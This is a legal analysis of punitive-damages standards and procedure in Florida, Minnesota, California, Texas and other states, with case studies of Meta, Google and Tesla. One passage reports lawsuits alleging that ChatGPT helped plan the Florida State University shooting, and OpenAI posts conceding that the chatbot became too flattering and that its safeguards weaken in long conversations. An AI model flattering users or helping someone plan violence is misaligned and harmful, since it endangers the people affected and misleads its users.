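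The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed in *Cohen v. Office Depot, Inc* (1999). Judge Carnes reasoned that a valid federal rule of procedure overrides a conflicting state law, whatever the state calls that law. Federal Rule 8(a)(3) allows a complaint to demand every remedy the plaintiff wants, while § 768.72 forbids it from demanding one of them. A plaintiff in federal court therefore needs neither evidence nor permission to plead punitive damages under Florida law. In *Cohen v. Office Depot Inc* (2000), the court withdrew another part of its opinion but kept this holding. The 1999 opinion left open whether Florida's separate ban on early wealth discovery applies in federal court.

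Minnesota's federal judges took the opposite view for about 30 years. Bullard and Wetterstrom trace the change to a 2017 decision by Magistrate Judge Franklin Noel, who relied on a newer U.S. Supreme Court case about conflicts between state law and federal rules. By July 2023, twelve of the district's judges had applied the federal rule on amending complaints in place of § 549.191, and two had considered the argument for doing so and rejected it. Those decisions did not directly settle whether plaintiffs could include a punitive damages claim in their original complaint. In *Handy Jones v. City of St. Paul* (2024), a federal judge held that they could.

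The U.S. Supreme Court has since strengthened the case against applying the gates in federal court. In January 2026 it ruled 9 to 0 that a Delaware law requiring malpractice plaintiffs to supply an affidavit from a medical professional does not apply there, according to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy* (2026). The decision did not concern punitive damages, but a gate like Florida's also demands evidence where the federal rules require only allegations. Bloomberg Government's *A Sleeper Supreme Court Case Opens Door to More Frivolous Suits* lists pleading rules for punitive damages among state requirements similar to Delaware's. Judges may take time to adjust. On the day of the *Berk* ruling, Mealey's *Request For Exemplary Damages In Water Damage Suit Dismissed Without Prejudice* (2026) reported that a Colorado federal judge had dismissed a claim for exemplary damages because the plaintiff had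 not shown a triable issue, which is the language of the state's gate.

The choice of court can therefore decide whether a gate applies. A Florida resident suing a California company for more than $75,000 can usually file in federal court and plead punitive damages at once. If she files in state court, the company can often move the case to federal court, but Herrington warns in *Under Berk, is state court better* (2026) that defendants who do so may lose state-law protections that force plaintiffs to test their claims early. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A Misstep on §549.191* (2020) objects that ignoring the gate undermines a basic aim of federal practice, which is to discourage plaintiffs from shopping for the friendlier court. The policy argument has force, but after *Berk* it is unlikely to persuade a federal judge who finds a direct conflict between the state law and a federal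 rule.

A plaintiff in federal court must still allege facts that plausibly meet the state's definition of misconduct. If she doesn't, the company can ask the judge to dismiss the punitive claim.

People suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have filed in federal court, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped the gunman plan the attack. In May 2026, News4Jax (2026) reported that the family of a man killed in the shooting had asked for punitive damages. Two injured students sued in the same court in July, and WCTV's *Two students injured in deadly 2025 Florida State campus shooting file lawsuits* (2026) quotes their lawyer incorrectly calling their suits the first against OpenAI to seek such damages. In a Florida state court, none of these plaintiffs could have included the request in a first complaint. In November 2026, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that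 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss amended versions of several suits over the shooting.

### Finding evidence before full discovery

A plaintiff who needs permission to plead punitive damages can often use discovery on her ordinary claim to gather the evidence she needs to get it. If she alleges that a product was defective, the company's internal tests of the defect are relevant to her claim for compensation, so she can request them before she seeks punitive damages. This is harder if the judge postpones discovery while the company seeks dismissal, or sets an early deadline for amending the complaint. She then has to look outside the company's files for proof of what it knew.

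The company's own publications are the easiest source of evidence. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026), from one of the Florida State suits, quotes a post in which OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and another admitting that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". But OpenAI published the first post about two weeks after the shooting and the second in August 2025, so neither proves what the company knew beforehand. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had cut safety testing before the attack to release models sooner. That would be better evidence of disregard, though Mall would probably need internal records to prove it. When a Florida court decides whether to let a plaintiff plead punitive damages, the posts could count as evidence, but the complaint's own allegations could not.

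Government investigators can demand records that a private plaintiff cannot yet obtain. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and has opened a separate criminal investigation, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The state's complaint contains only allegations. Internal documents made public through the case, or findings by a court or regulator after hearing evidence, would help other plaintiffs much more.

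An employee or former employee may be able to prove knowledge directly. An engineer who attended a meeting where managers discussed a failed test can describe it in an affidavit, but one who only heard about it from colleagues is much less useful. Employees may hesitate to help if they have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their careers. Under *Perlmutter*, a Florida judge would consider the engineer's affidavit without hearing the managers' version, so one such witness might be enough for the judge to allow the claim. A Missouri judge would also read the managers' affidavits.

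## California's test: malice, oppression, fraud and despicable conduct

A California plaintiff can usually plead punitive damages without a judge's permission, but to win them she must prove malice, oppression or fraud. *Civil Code section 3294* defines two forms of malice, so she has four ways to qualify.

| Ground | What the defendant did | State of mind | Must the conduct be despicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
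| Malice by intent | Any conduct that meets the intent requirement | Intent to injure the plaintiff | No |
| Malice by disregard | Endangered other people's rights or safety | Willful and conscious disregard of those rights or that safety | Yes |
| Oppression | Subjected a person to cruel and unjust hardship | Conscious disregard of that person's rights | Yes |
| Fraud | Lied about or concealed a material fact | Knowledge of the fact, and intent to deprive someone of property or legal rights or to cause other injury | No |

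Intent to injure is rarely at issue in a product case, because a company that sells a dangerous product usually does so for profit and would prefer that its customers not be hurt. Most plaintiffs therefore rely on the second form of malice, which requires proof that the defendant knew it was endangering people, chose to go ahead, and behaved despicably in doing so. If the defendant is a company, § 3294(b) also requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible.

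Trial judges explain these terms to jurors with standard instructions. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3948. Punitive Damages* (2023), conduct is despicable if it is "so vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it. The Council's notes quote *Pfeifer v. John Crane, Inc.* (2013), an asbestos case in which an appeal court confirmed that jurors may infer malice from indirect evidence. So a plaintiff who has no memo in which a manager admits that customers will die might instead show that the manager received alarming test results, turned down a cheap repair and told the sales staff to keep quiet.

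Oppression fits better when the defendant dealt directly with the plaintiff, as an insurer does with a policyholder. In *Major v. Western Home* (2009), a jury found that an insurer had delayed paying the owners of a house destroyed by fire. It found oppression but not malice, and awarded $646,471.53 in punitive damages, roughly the same as the compensation. The appeal court saw no contradiction, because malice requires "willful and conscious" disregard and oppression requires only "conscious" disregard. The insurer's lawyers objected, in Horvitz & Levy's *Major v. Western Home* (2009), that the court never explained how a company could consciously disregard someone's rights without doing so willfully. The objection is reasonable, and a plaintiff would be unwise to rely on the distinction in a product case.

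Fraud includes hiding a fact as well as lying about it. Suppose a company's tests show that its heaters can catch fire, and managers remove the results from the safety information they give buyers. That is strong evidence of concealment, but under the Judicial Council's instruction, the plaintiff must also prove that the company intended to harm her. The managers will answer that they meant to sell heaters, not to injure anyone. She can reply that they intended to take her money for a heater she would have refused to buy if she had known of the danger, and that this is also a harm.

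### From drunk driving to the Ford Pinto

Before section 3294 defined malice, the California Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979) that a plaintiff could recover punitive damages by proving that the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. The court rejected the argument, which defendants used to make, that malice meant a wish to hurt someone. The driver in *Taylor* had no such wish, but the plaintiff alleged that he was an alcoholic with several convictions for drunk driving, had already caused one serious accident while drunk, and was drinking at the wheel when he hit the plaintiff.

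Two years later, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court applied the same idea to a manufacturer. A Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, another car hit it from behind, and the fuel tank caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could leak in collisions at moderate speed, and its engineers knew of remedies that cost a few dollars a car. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award and condemned Ford for weighing human lives against corporate profits.

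The legislature wrote conscious disregard into the statute in 1980. In 1987 it made the test harder to meet by requiring "despicable" conduct and disregard that is "willful" as well as conscious, and by raising the burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence. Those changes apply to every case whose first trial began on or after January 1, 1988.

The California Supreme Court explained the effect of the new wording in *College Hospital, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1994), which arose from a psychiatric patient's affair with a hospital employee. The court held that, unless the defendant intended to injure the plaintiff, the plaintiff must now prove despicable conduct in addition to willful and conscious disregard.

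The jurors in *Grimshaw* never had to make that extra finding, so a plaintiff who relies on the case today has to explain why similar conduct was also despicable. A manufacturer that sells a convertible knowing that it protects passengers less well than a saloon in a rollover has accepted a known danger, but few jurors would call its conduct vile if the brochure disclosed the risk. They are more likely to do so if the company hid the danger, could have removed it for a few dollars, or sold the product to children.

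### Whether a small chance of enormous harm is "probable"

Under the Judicial Council's instruction, a defendant acts with knowing disregard when it is "aware of the probable dangerous consequences" of its conduct and deliberately fails to avoid them. A company does not meet this test if it should have seen the danger but did not, or if it saw the danger and took serious precautions that failed.

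The word "probable" is the hardest to apply. It comes from *Taylor* and does not appear in the statute's definition of malice. Neither *Taylor* nor the instruction specifies how likely the harm must be. That makes little difference if a product injures customers every month, but it could decide a case about conduct that will almost certainly hurt nobody but might kill thousands of people.

A defendant can argue that in ordinary English a 1-in-1,000 event is improbable, however terrible it would be. Punitive damages are a punishment, and a company should be able to tell beforehand what will expose it to them. Ford made a related argument in *Grimshaw*, where the trial judge had let jurors infer malice from conscious disregard of the "possible" results of Ford's conduct. Ford objected that this would let plaintiffs attack almost any design, because a safer one is nearly always possible. The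 appeal court upheld the award, but the later Judicial Council instruction uses "probable," and the legislature has since narrowed the test.

A plaintiff can point to the statute, which requires disregard of safety but sets no minimum probability, and to the facts of *Taylor*. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so if "probable" meant more likely than not, the driver in the case that introduced the word would have escaped punishment. Someone who loads one bullet into a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger will probably do no harm, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had not consciously disregarded the stranger's safety. On this reading, a consequence is "probable" if it is a real and recognised danger of the conduct, and what counts as a real danger depends partly on how bad the harm would be.

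These examples show that the harm can be less likely than not, but not that it can be very unlikely. The revolver has a 1-in-6 chance of firing, and the driver in *Taylor* had already caused a serious crash while drunk.

*Grimshaw* gives less support than it first appears to for punishing a company over a small chance of a mass accident. Any one Pinto was very unlikely to burn its occupants, but Ford sold so many that some fires were almost certain. Suppose a million people use one product, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury. A second product has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a single accident that would seriously injure 100,000 people. Each product would injure 100 people on average, but the first company knows that it will hurt people, while the second has a 99.9 percent chance of hurting nobody. *Grimshaw* supports punishing the first company. To punish the second, a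 court would have to treat an unlikely accident as probable because it would injure so many people.

The defendant probably has the stronger argument here when the danger is a single event with odds of 1 in 1,000 or less. Its position is weaker when the company's own staff put the odds at several percent, because the case then starts to resemble the revolver. A plaintiff hurt by a smaller accident can also avoid much of the problem. She can try to show that her kind of injury was probable and that managers knew it, then use the larger danger as evidence of how reprehensible their conduct was.

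A plaintiff could also try to prove fraud, whose definition does not depend on how likely the harm was. A 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster can be a material fact, since many people would refuse to take that risk. A company that knew of the risk and hid it may have committed fraud even if a court would not call the disaster probable. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company intended to cause harm.

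### The claims and evidence in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. brought the most prominent recent case to use the California test against technology companies. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said she became addicted to them and that this worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She also sued TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, but both settled before trial. Hers was the first bellwether, or test case, among thousands of similar suits before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

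The law firm JGL Law lists three central allegations: that the companies negligently designed features such as infinite scrolling, personalised feeds and push notifications to encourage compulsive use; that they knew these features could harm minors but did not adequately warn them; and that they deliberately targeted young users whose psychological vulnerabilities they understood. In an early ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl described the issue as whether a company may maximise its revenue at the expense of minors' health. In November 2025 she refused to decide the case for the companies without a trial, according to *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025) by Panish Shea Ravipudi, a firm on Kaley's trial team.

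At trial her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, used internal documents about the companies' targets for user engagement. One set out YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising viewing time to more than 1 billion hours a day by the end of 2016, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Such a target is good evidence of motive but weak evidence of malice, because a company can want people to watch more without knowing that watching harms them. Lanier therefore also had to show that the companies knew of the danger, and he argued that they knew children's developing minds were especially vulnerable and targeted them anyway.

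Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified for a day. He denied that Meta designs its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them, and disputed internal documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" because he appeared to change parts of it. Jurors who disbelieve an executive's account of the company's aims may be more willing to infer bad intent from its documents.

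The defence focused on causation. Meta and Google cited evidence of abuse and family trouble in Kaley's early childhood, and medical records in which social media played only a small part. No one had diagnosed her with any addiction. Meta has since made a broader version of this argument in a case brought by several states, where it stressed that the standard American manual of mental disorders does not recognise social media addiction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). If experts disagree about whether a danger exists, a company can argue that it did not knowingly disregard one. Companies have also made this argument in appeals over talc and the weedkiller Roundup.

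### The verdict

Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On March 25, 2026, they found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. They also found malice. They awarded $3 million in compensation and, after a short second phase on punishment, $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70 percent of each sum and Google 30 percent, or $4.2 million and $1.8 million in total, respectively.

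In California, at least nine of the twelve jurors must agree on a civil verdict. The Daily Journal reports that the jury voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3, the minimum, on damages and how to divide them. It doesn't report the vote on malice, which also needed at least nine jurors.

*Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, from Kaley's lawyers at Lanier Law Firm, says the jurors found "malice, oppression, and fraud," whereas the Daily Journal and Fortune mention only malice. California's standard verdict forms ask about all three grounds in one question, joined by "or," so a yes answer doesn't show which ground the jury accepted. Citing the verdict as proof that the companies committed fraud would be risky.

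The second phase was brief because the jurors had already decided that the companies deserved punishment. They learned that Meta had about $217 billion in stockholder equity and Google's parent company had about $415 billion. Lanier told them the conduct was "reprehensible to a generation." Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, replied that the case concerned one plaintiff, which echoes the rule in *Williams* against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case.

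Google's lawyer, Luis Li, listed YouTube's safety features, including a separate children's service, parental controls and limits on notifications. Some had existed for more than a decade. Lanier dismissed them as "band-aids." Safety features are also relevant to malice, because the plaintiff must prove that the company deliberately failed to avoid the danger. The jurors found malice against both companies, so they evidently did not think that offering some precautions ruled it out.

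The jurors took about 40 minutes to set the punitive amount. Meta's $2.1 million was about one thousandth of 1 percent of its equity. Two jurors said the panel had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what Kaley had been through and what work she could now do. That method measures her loss more than it sets a punishment, so the modest award is poor evidence of how badly the jurors thought the companies had behaved.

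### Judge Kuhl's reasons and the appeal

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9, 2026. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reported that she found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive award.

Her reasons on punitive damages differed for the two companies. She found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety. For Google, she cited substantial evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of young users' safety. Both passages appear in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a firm that represents Kaley. Neither passage addresses whether the conduct was despicable or how probable the harm was.

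The finding against Meta closely follows the statute. The finding against Google is closer to the criticism of Ford in *Grimshaw* and looks easier to attack, because almost every company could spend more on precautions and so puts some profit ahead of safety. Since *College Hospital*, a plaintiff has had to show that such a choice was despicable as well as selfish. Kaley's lawyers can answer that the users were children, which makes the choice much harder to excuse.

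Kuhl could let the verdict stand without agreeing with it. On the motion to overturn it, she had to ask only whether substantial evidence, read in Kaley's favour, supported the jury. On the motion for a new trial she could weigh the evidence herself, so her denial of that motion gives the malice finding somewhat more support. Such motions sometimes succeed. In *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2026), another California trial judge denied a new trial in Joy Slagel's suit against the insurer Liberty Mutual and let the non-economic damages stand, but struck out the whole punitive award.

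Both companies appealed in July 2026. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) covered Meta's notice of appeal, and its *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) covered Google's a few days later. The companies were to file their arguments after the notices.

A Meta spokesperson, quoted in CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, called the plaintiff's theory an attempt to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment. If the appeal court agrees, it can throw out the verdict without deciding whether the evidence proved malice. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl held that it does not cover the companies' own design choices, and she had repeatedly instructed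 the jurors not to consider content.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed the companies' appeal in the federal suits as premature. The court reasoned that Section 230 is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued, according to Novak Jones in *US court rules Meta, other tech companies must face thousands of lawsuits*. The ruling let more than 3,000 cases continue but did not settle whether the defence would succeed.

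Even if the verdict survives, it won't settle how California law treats rare disasters. Kaley's lawyers argued that popular features were harming many children in daily use, so the jurors did not have to decide whether a remote danger can be probable. The case is more useful to plaintiffs with evidence that a company knew its product was regularly hurting people. The trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but the jury and the trial judge who reviewed the verdict accepted that ordinary software features could support a finding of malice even though the harm was psychological and the companies offered safety tools.

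The next Los Angeles test cases ended without verdicts, so they did not show whether other juries would agree. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C., who then dropped the remaining claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with all four companies. The last settlement came on November 2, 2026, after jury selection had begun. As a result, Zuckerberg and other executives did not have to testify as planned, and the companies' internal documents did not come out at that trial. Those documents might have helped later plaintiffs prove what managers knew.

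## Gross negligence and recklessness tests in Texas, Florida and other states

California jurors are instructed to decide whether a company knew that harm was "probable". In Texas, the potential severity of the harm also matters, which should help a plaintiff when a company ran a small risk of a disaster. But Texas judges' interpretation of the rule may remove much of that help.

### The two parts of the Texas test

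A Texas plaintiff can recover exemplary damages by proving fraud, malice or gross negligence. Malice requires a specific intent to cause substantial injury, so plaintiffs in product cases usually rely on gross negligence.

Section 41.001(11) of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code defines gross negligence in two parts, which a state appeals court set out in *Dennis Rayner and Joe Tex Xpress, Inc. v. Krista Dillon*, a trucking case. First, the conduct must have been extremely risky, given the "probability and magnitude" of the potential harm to others. Second, the defendant must have had "actual, subjective awareness of the risk" and gone ahead with conscious indifference to the rights, safety or welfare of others.

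The first part is objective. The jury considers how dangerous the conduct was from the defendant's position at the time, so a later accident does not prove that the risk was extreme. The second part depends on what the defendant actually knew, not what it should have known. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must usually trace that knowledge to a vice-principal, roughly a senior manager. The jury must be unanimous.

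The test comes from *Transportation Insurance Co. v. Moriel* (1994), in which the Texas Supreme Court interpreted an older statute. The statute referred to indifference toward "the person affected", whereas the court's test referred to harm to "others". The State Bar of Texas (2020) quotes both in its draft notes on jury instructions. The legislature later adopted the court's wording almost unchanged.

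*Moriel* concerned a workers' compensation insurer that had delayed paying for an injured man's medical tests. The court found too little evidence of gross negligence. An insurer that refuses a claim with no reasonable basis owes damages for bad faith, but it may not have exposed anyone to an extreme risk. It could owe punitive damages only if it knew that its refusal would probably cause something much worse than the usual trouble of an unpaid claim, such as death or financial ruin.

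In *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Ellender* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld a finding of gross negligence against Mobil. Eli Ellender, a contract worker at a Mobil refinery, died of leukaemia after years of exposure to benzene. Mobil monitored its own employees' exposure and gave them protection, but did not do the same for contract workers. The precautions it took for its employees were good evidence that it understood the danger.

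In *U-Haul International v. Waldrip* (2012), a rental truck with a faulty parking brake rolled over a customer and badly injured him. The jury found the U-Haul companies grossly negligent, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the evidence could not support the finding, because poor maintenance and a severe injury do not by themselves establish gross negligence.

The court was equally strict in *Medina v. Zuniga* (2019). A teenager turning out of a parking lot hit a pedestrian on the sidewalk after seeing her only moments before the impact. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois, the court accepted that his driving was "thoughtless, careless, and risky" but observed that many people drive that way. It rejected the finding of gross negligence because the risk was not extreme.

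### Whether magnitude can make up for low probability

*Moriel* and *Ellender* also contain a sentence, which defendants like to quote, defining an extreme risk as the likelihood of serious injury to the plaintiff, not a remote possibility of injury or even a high probability of minor harm. Read literally, this sets a minimum probability, so a disaster that was only remotely possible would not qualify, however many people it would have killed.

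The sentence is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires juries to consider probability and magnitude together. It also refers to "the plaintiff" where the statute refers to "others", a difference that matters greatly in a mass accident. If a company knowingly creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 of a city's million residents, the risk to any one resident is 1 in 100,000, which most people would call remote, but the expected toll for the city is ten deaths.

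A plaintiff can argue that the court was describing ordinary accidents. In *Moriel* and *Medina* the harm fell on one person, so the court had no reason to consider potential harm a thousand times greater. If a remote chance could never be an extreme risk, the word "magnitude" would do little more than exclude minor injuries.

The company's best reply is that the legislature adopted the *Moriel* definition after the court had explained it, and presumably accepted that explanation. *Medina* also supports the company. In *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element* (2019), the defence firm Hawkins Parnell & Young reads the case as a sign that the court will keep considering numerical evidence of probability. The firm expects this to help defendants in asbestos cases, where an expert can often testify that a small exposure added very little to a worker's chance of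 disease.

The plaintiff has the better argument from the statute's text, although more of the cases support the company. In Texas, a known 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths could plausibly count as an extreme risk. A known chance of 1 in 10,000 probably would not, unless the court abandoned the "remote possibility" language. As in California, a company is in a weaker position if its own staff put the odds at several percent. In Texas, their report would be evidence for both parts of the test.

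### How other states treat probability and magnitude

Florida allows punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct requires that the defendant actually knew the conduct was wrong and that injury to the claimant was highly probable. Gross negligence is conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it. That definition includes no minimum probability of injury. In cases about defective cars, however, the Florida Supreme Court requires "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". It applied that standard in *Chrysler Corp. v. Wolmer* (1986) to throw out a punitive award.

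Minnesota's § 549.20 requires deliberate disregard for the rights or safety of others. The defendant must know of or intentionally disregard facts that create "a high probability of injury", and then deliberately act anyway. The seriousness of the danger to the public can affect the amount of the award, but it does not lower the probability that the plaintiff must prove.

Arizona requires an "evil mind" for punitive damages. The Arizona Supreme Court explained this standard for negligence cases in *Swift Transportation v. Carman* (2022), which arose from a truck crash on a wet highway. The defendant's conduct must be outrageous and create "a substantial risk of tremendous harm", showing a conscious and deliberate disregard of other people's interests, so gross negligence alone is not enough.

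Many other states draw on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement supports punitive damages for outrageous conduct that arises from an evil motive or from "reckless indifference to the rights of others". It keeps the traditional definition of recklessness, which doesn't require the defendant to have recognised the danger.

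| Rule | Probability required | Awareness required | Role of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, gross negligence | More than a remote possibility, according to the courts | Actual awareness of the risk | The jury considers it together with probability |
| Florida, gross negligence | No stated minimum | Conscious disregard or indifference | Not in the definition, but car cases require disregard for human life |
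| Florida, intentional misconduct | High probability of injury to the claimant | Actual knowledge of that probability and of the wrong | None stated |
| Minnesota, deliberate disregard | High probability of injury | Knowledge of the facts that create it, or intentional disregard of them | Affects the amount only |
| Arizona, "evil mind" in negligence cases | Substantial risk | Conscious and deliberate disregard | The potential harm must be tremendous |
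| Restatement (Second), reckless indifference | Substantially greater risk than negligence requires | Knowledge of the facts, or reason to know them | Helps determine how unreasonable the risk was |

Suppose one company knows its conduct has a 30 percent chance of breaking somebody's arm or leg, and another knows its conduct has a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand people. On average, the first causes 0.3 broken limbs and the second causes ten deaths. Suppose also that both harms occur, so there are plaintiffs with real injuries.

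In Minnesota the first company is more likely to face punitive damages, although it risked far less harm, because a 30 percent chance may not be a "high probability" but a 1 percent chance certainly isn't. If the second company took the same risk in 100 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent. The plaintiffs would then try to define the misconduct as the whole series of attempts, and the company would insist on judging each one separately.

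Arizona's test favours the opposite result, because a thousand deaths are "tremendous harm" and a broken limb is not. The second company would have to argue that a 1 percent risk is not "substantial", which would be hard to persuade a jury of after so many deaths.

Florida's intentional misconduct rule probably applies to neither company, because neither knew that injury was highly probable. Both might be grossly negligent, but the second would fit the manslaughter standard much better. In Texas, a 30 percent chance is not remote, so the first company would argue that one broken limb is too limited a harm to make the risk extreme. The second company's case would depend on the unresolved conflict between the statute and the "remote possibility" sentence. Under the Restatement, much would depend on how easily each company could have avoided the danger. The newer Restatement (Third) makes this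 explicit by comparing the burden of a precaution with the magnitude of the risk. If an easy precaution would have prevented a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths, omitting it looks plainly reckless.

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most important recent test of Florida's standard concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

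On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. The car's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

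Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the evidence. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed only a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking, and later admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet.

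The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had made this kind of misuse easy. Its manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee turn it on elsewhere. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which the system issues after repeated signs of inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

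The National Transportation Safety Board had also warned Tesla after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent such systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not reply. One of the plaintiffs' experts concluded that Tesla already had the technology to block Autopilot on Card Sound Road.

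The marketing evidence was more vivid but less closely connected to the crash. A Tesla commercial announced that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of it, and one car crashed during filming. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" in 2016, and two days before the crash he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, although he expected it to stop for a parked car. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (about 7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, but that gave Tesla reason to worry that other customers believed the same.

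### Why the punitive claim reached the jury

Tesla asked Bloom to reject the punitive claim before trial. It relied on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot. The court described the features as "state-of-the-art" and found that the record did not show Tesla knew, or should have known, that they were likely to cause death or great bodily injury.

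Bloom refused in June 2025. She reasoned that a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profits, because it had declined to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads despite being warned and being able to do so. She thought *Banner* was different because it concerned permission to plead the claim and because the record there seemed to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it.

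The trial ended in August 2025, and the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, or $129 million together. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

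According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not been driving, so Tesla could still blame McGee for their crash but not the plaintiffs.

### Tesla's challenge to the verdict

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no reasonable jury could have found conduct equivalent to manslaughter. It called *Banner* a nearly identical case and noted that the plaintiff there had gathered her evidence in discovery before the Fourth District ruled. Tesla reasoned that evidence too weak to support pleading a claim must also be too weak to prove it. It added that its car met 2019 industry standards.

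Tesla also argued that the case for punitive damages had narrowed since Bloom's earlier ruling. She had barred the safety board's opinions and conclusions from the trial. According to Tesla, she had also decided that neither its marketing nor its handling of crash data after the accident could justify punitive damages, because neither had a sufficient connection to the plaintiffs' injuries. The remaining possible grounds were Tesla's development of Autopilot and its response to earlier accidents.

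Tesla claimed to have taken the danger seriously. Its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and in 2016 it had introduced the strikeout system to discourage this. It argued that the plaintiffs had shown, at most, that experts disagreed about whether it had done enough. The plaintiffs had a good answer: McGee had triggered the safeguard 23 times in three months, and a driver could reset it by shifting into park, which suggests that Tesla had notice its precautions were failing. But this proves conscious disregard only if the people responsible for Autopilot knew about such behaviour, and a log entry does not prove that any of them read it.

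The plaintiffs in *Benavides* relied on dozens of accidents that Tesla had reported to federal regulators in 2018 and 2019. Judge Bloom told the jurors to consider them only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla objected that none involved a driver pressing the accelerator while looking away from the road. As in *Grimshaw*, the danger came from separate accidents across a large fleet, so *Benavides* is a poor guide to cases about a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

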